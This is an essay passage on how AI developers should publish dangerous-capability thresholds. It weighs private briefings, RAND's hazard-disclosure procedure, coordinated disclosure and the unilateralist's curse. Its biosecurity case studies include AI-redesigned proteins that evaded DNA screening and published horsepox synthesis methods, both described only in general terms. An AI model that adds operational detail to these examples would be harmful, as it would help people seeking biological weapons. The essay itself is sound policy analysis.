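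They also could not see the attack scenarios that the experts had developed with the model, or the conversations behind the ratings. Publishing those would be reckless. They were more troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its private evidence on chemical and biological risks, although METR had tested the same model's ability to automate AI research.

Most of what the reviewers asked for would not help an attacker. Anthropic could recruit more experts, test the model with more computing power and let an outside body examine the evidence, all without naming another step or agent. These gaps are therefore a poor argument for more specific thresholds. They do show that the need to keep dangerous details secret doesn't justify every omission. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) attributes its redactions to proprietary information and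 preliminary analyses as well as to material that could help attackers.

### What private briefing can repair

People who worry about naming reasonably argue that most defenders don't need to read about dangerous capabilities in public, because a company or government can brief them privately. Private briefings work well for some of the people who need names, but badly for others.

| Who needs the name | How specific it must be | What a private briefing repairs |
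|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Particular steps | Most of the loss |
| DNA suppliers and large AI companies | Types of capability, sometimes steps | Much of the loss, if they can all be reached |
| Makers of small biological AI tools | Types of capability | Little, because there are hundreds of tools and more keep appearing |
| Legislators | Broad categories for laws, more for spending | Their own understanding, but not their ability to explain a rule |
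| Readers judging a developer | Types of capability and test results | Very little, unless a trusted reviewer reports back |

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of a leak that year, and a group of 200 has about an 87% chance. Attackers who saw a leaked list would also learn that experts had thought the items worth hiding. Private briefing therefore suits a few evaluators who need to know particular steps, but it would be a poor way to tell thousands of biologists about a broad category they could read about in the Fink report.

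Private access can also improve what the public reads. After seeing unpublished material on the risk of Claude models automating research, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review. Readers never saw the unpublished material, but they learned that a reviewer who had seen it found the argument inadequate. The same arrangement could work for biological risks.

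Outside review works only if readers trust the reviewer, so they still have to defer to someone else's judgment. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed Anthropic's September report on misuse before its release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Anthropic had said it couldn't establish what the scientists intended. The public can't tell whether Weber knew more or drew a stronger conclusion from the same facts.

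Legislators also have trouble defending a rule when they can't name the capability behind it. A senator who has had a classified briefing may be right to vote for a costly safeguard, but voters and companies will hear only that the reasons are secret. Opponents can't point out errors in reasons they haven't heard, and the next legislature may repeal a rule that nobody could explain.

A private arrangement cannot replace a published threshold for readers who want to know whether a developer kept its promises. If a company told a reviewer in confidence which capabilities it fears, the two could later agree on a weaker definition without anyone else knowing. Outside audits would help, but someone has to request them. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had gained the power to demand an external review of the company's risk reports, had not yet used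 it.

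## Whether careful wording and timing can warn without directing attackers

A developer that must publish a threshold can still choose how to word it, how much publicity to seek and whom to tell first. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested varying the timing and audience of machine-learning research releases as well as their content. For example, a team can publish on a fixed date, wait for an outside event, or reassess the risk every two months as defences improve. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not test these options, and there is still very little direct evidence of how any of them affects attackers.

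### Choices of wording

A broad name such as "biological weapons" barely narrows an attacker's search. Broad wording is less effective at keeping the idea from people who had never thought of it, since Zawahiri said his interest came from warnings about a whole class of weapons. It also makes a promise harder to check. A June 2024 proposal for sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities drew on interviews with 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. According to the proposal, vague definitions would lead companies to report too much to government because they feared liability, or too little because they doubted that legal protections covered them.

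Listing many capabilities without ranking them makes it harder for an attacker to find the best one. If the best option is on an unranked list of 20, he needs to examine about ten on average to find it, compared with about three on a reliable shortlist of five. A developer could pad the list with harmless items, a form of pooling, but this would mislead regulators and waste evaluators' time.

Even an unranked list can imply a ranking, for example when a company describes eight tests for one capability and one for each of the others. No known attack has resulted from governments' unranked lists of dangerous research, but that is weak evidence that such lists are safe. Declining to rank capabilities also does little to prevent misuse where experts have already published a ranking, as they have for biological AI models.

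Dry wording and a quiet release do more to limit notoriety and exaggerated claims that a weapon is easy to make. They also mean that fewer people hear the warning. The best evidence that presentation matters comes from suicide reporting. In 1987 Austrian specialists persuaded newspapers to stop covering suicides on the Vienna underground in dramatic detail, and suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of the year. But the numbers were small, no similar city served as a comparison, and findings about suicide transfer poorly to weapons.

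A quiet warning may also fail to get defenders to act, which is partly why Wein publicised his milk scenario. A developer needs publicity less because it can install safeguards on its own model without persuading anyone else, so it loses little by publishing a threshold without a vivid scenario.

### Deciding what to withhold before drafting

Redaction bars and late disputes both arise when somebody notices a danger after a document exists. Lewis and colleagues recommended anticipating hazards before scientists do the work. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for doing this at RAND, an American research organisation.

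Along with the project proposal, the lead researcher fills in a short form, which usually takes less than half an hour. She says whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one, or amplify an existing one. If she answers "yes" or "maybe", she describes the possible harm, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, and what benefits the world would lose if the information stayed private. Managers then decide whether the project should go ahead and can ask a board of internal and outside experts for advice.

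The researcher completes a longer form within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint. She scores how likely misuse is and how serious the consequences would be, each from 1 to 5. She repeats both forms at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

The scores place the project on a grid that leads to one of four recommendations:

- Proceed, with no restrictions.
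- Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data.
- Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
- Do not do the research.

For example, a team whose project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence would publish its results without its methods. Managers also weigh the benefits and make the final decision, so the outside experts can't overrule them.

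The question about amplifying existing hazards covers attention hazards, but the recommendations don't suit them well. Withholding methods doesn't prevent harm that comes from the conclusion, and withholding the botulinum toxin H sequence made the conclusion more newsworthy. The four recommendations don't include using plainer words or publishing without a press release, although managers may add their own measures. Atanda and colleagues also describe published research as al-Qaeda's guide to anthrax. They cite the magazine article that quotes Zawahiri's message about American warnings but don't mention the message.

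The paper acknowledges that the grid handles rare disasters badly. It can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same likelihood score, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. Any serious harm from naming a capability would probably be an unlikely disaster, so a developer shouldn't rely on the grid alone. RAND staff tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing projects. The paper is not peer-reviewed and reports no evidence that the procedure prevents misuse.

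The early reviews that Hanke and colleagues proposed for biological AI models would also cover any model that a developer planned to train on sensitive pathogen data. A review could end with a conditional promise, such as limiting the model to vetted users if tests reveal a particular ability. Outsiders would then learn less from a later restriction, because they would know the rule had come first. But if the developer publishes the promise, it has to name the ability, which could direct attackers to it.

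An early review is also less useful for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whose dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone intending them. Someone who builds a narrow biological model usually knows what it is for, but Hanke and colleagues concede that even these researchers might not flag their own work if they could lose time or funding because of a review.

### Telling defenders first

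Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous requests. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleagues found that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that the software often failed to flag them. The Tech (2025), an MIT student newspaper, reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them at the workshop that they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

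According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially for ten months with partners across several sectors to study the weakness and develop a fix. They told the public only after companies had widely adopted the fix. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that, before the weakness was fixed, the team was willing to tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software, said of such people that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This applies the idea of counterfactual possession to choosing an audience. A person who could easily find the weakness alone gains little from hearing about it, and may be able to help fix it.

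Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed about what the paper should contain. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the general finding and placed sensitive data and code with a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty.

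This arrangement solves a problem that defeated the plan to redact the H5N1 papers in 2012, when no agency would agree to distribute the missing details. Microsoft also gave the non-profit an endowment to keep the arrangement going, and the rules allow the non-profit to release material once the risk subsides. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a similar plan, proposed in January 2026, to restrict access to biological AI tools themselves according to their risk.

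Companies had mostly fixed the screening weakness before the public heard about it. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* notes that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the redesigned proteins, and a fix protects only the companies that install it. The danger may also have been smaller than people feared. Hanke and colleagues report that the redesigned proteins were not active enough in later laboratory tests.

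The announcement was carefully timed but well publicized. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) links to a feature article, a podcast and a blog post, all dated four days after the paper. The company called the discovery the first biological "zero day", a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. An attacker who had never thought of using AI to evade screening could have got the idea from this publicity, and nobody knows whether any did. The delay made the idea less useful to such an attacker but did not make it less noticeable.

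The June 2024 proposal would create a similar route for AI capabilities. Developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers and anyone else who finds evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to the agency that leads on that type of risk. That agency would verify the evidence and prepare a response with other defenders, such as AI companies or DNA suppliers, before the public learned of the capability.

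In one invented example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Agencies use the model to find those weaknesses and get them repaired. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

Engineers can often fix software within weeks, but biological defenses such as a new vaccine or a large stock of protective masks take much longer, and another company may announce the same capability in the meantime. In the proposal's biological example, governments would therefore only track progress and develop countermeasures gradually. The proposal also relied partly on a reporting duty in the 2023 executive order on AI. That order is no longer in force, so the proposal would now need another legal basis or voluntary reports.

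When a model reaches a threshold, it makes sense for the developer to add safeguards and brief defenders before announcing it. But the developer should publish the threshold itself before having to act on it, because the threshold is a promise that outsiders need to be able to read beforehand.

### When several bodies can each publish

A developer's restraint achieves little if somebody else publishes anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups whose members all want the best for everyone but can each act alone. The curse is that such a group will act too often, because the most optimistic member decides for all of them.

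Suppose six developers each estimate the value of publishing a certain sentence, where a negative number means it would do more harm than good. The true value is −10. Their estimates are −25, −18, −12, −7, −2 and +4, so the average is exactly right. But the developer who estimated +4 publishes the sentence, and the other five cannot prevent the harm by withholding it themselves.

If each body has an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful publication for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of *N* bodies publishes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With a 10% chance of error each, the chance of publication is 10% for one body, 47% for six and 88% for 20. Developers consult many of the same experts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If six bodies made all the same mistakes, the chance would fall to 10%, but all six would publish whenever one did.

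Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which each body becomes less willing to act alone. The bodies can share their reasoning and try to decide together. If they can't talk, each can ask what it would conclude if it knew it was the most optimistic. The curse also works in reverse when any member can block a decision, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A company that gave each of six reviewers a veto over every sentence would probably publish too little.

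The horsepox dispute is a partial example. In January 2018 the virologist David Evans, of the University of Alberta, and his colleagues published their methods for assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the claimed benefits didn't justify this. But *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concluded that the published methods would help only highly experienced people, and that even they would need more time and money.

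Experts disagreed about the value of publishing, but publication required only one willing team and one willing journal. Two journals had already rejected the paper, whatever their reasons, but that could not keep the methods private once a third accepted it.

In other ways the case fits the theory less well. Nobody knows how many laboratories had considered the same experiment and decided against it. Evans also worked with a company that wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. And the journal controlled only the methods, because journalists had reported the result in July 2017, six months before the paper appeared. The published methods therefore can't explain all the coverage that worried Esvelt.

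AI developers that publish thresholds separately face the unilateralist's curse mainly when those thresholds become more specific. Six large companies already have nearly the same threshold for helping novices with biological threats, so another copy gives attackers little new information. But suppose five of them privately decide that naming one decisive obstacle is too risky, and the sixth names it because its staff think it is obvious. An attacker can then learn about the obstacle from the sixth company's policy, even though the other five withheld it.

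A developer that plans to be more specific than its competitors should ask them why they have said less, possibly through the Frontier Model Forum, which already compares their thresholds. Their reasons may have nothing to do with safety, since a vague threshold is easier to satisfy. An outside evaluator or government official should take part, because companies on their own could agree on weak wording and call it caution.

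### Choosing between three versions of a sentence

Here is a deliberately generic threshold, similar to those already in print, with a vaguer and a redacted version.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Named | We will add stronger safeguards before release if a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known biological weapons. |
| Vaguer | We will add stronger safeguards before release if a model can significantly help people to cause severe harm. |
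| Redacted | We will add stronger safeguards before release if a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to [redacted for public safety]. |

A developer could choose by working through these questions in order:

1. Would the named version tell a capable but inattentive attacker something that widely read sources haven't, or confirm something he has good reason to doubt? If not, publish it in dry language.
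2. If so, do outsiders need that information to judge whether the company has kept its promise? If not, leave it out under a general rule announced in advance.
3. If they do need it, would broader wording still let them judge? If so, use the broader wording.
4. If only the specific wording will do, can defenders fix or prepare for the problem within a reasonable time? If so, tell them first and publish afterwards.
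5. If they can't, have comparable developers decided to say less? Ask them why, and get an outside opinion before publishing.

The named version passes at the first question because newspapers have reported this worry for years, hardly anyone doubts that such weapons would be dangerous, and the sentence names no agent, method or obstacle for an attacker to concentrate on.

Leaving the dangerous capability out of a threshold provides almost no protection, because an attacker can read it in another company's policy. It also makes the company's safety commitment much weaker. Evaluators could not tell whether to test for biology, computer attacks or fraud, and after almost any test the company could dispute that its model had reached the threshold.

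The redacted version is even worse. Anyone can fill the gap by comparing it with the other companies' policies, and will then know that this developer considered a familiar danger too sensitive to print. A journalist might well report the redaction, but the full sentence would hardly be news.

The answer changes if the sentence names one obstacle that experts privately consider decisive and that the press has never singled out. On the first question, an attacker could now learn something from the sentence. Outsiders need to know that the company tests for such obstacles, but most of them don't need to know which one matters most, so the answer to the third question is again to describe the type of capability. The company can tell its evaluators in confidence what the obstacle is. It should also say in its policy that it never publishes individual obstacles, so that leaving this one out doesn't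 draw attention to it.
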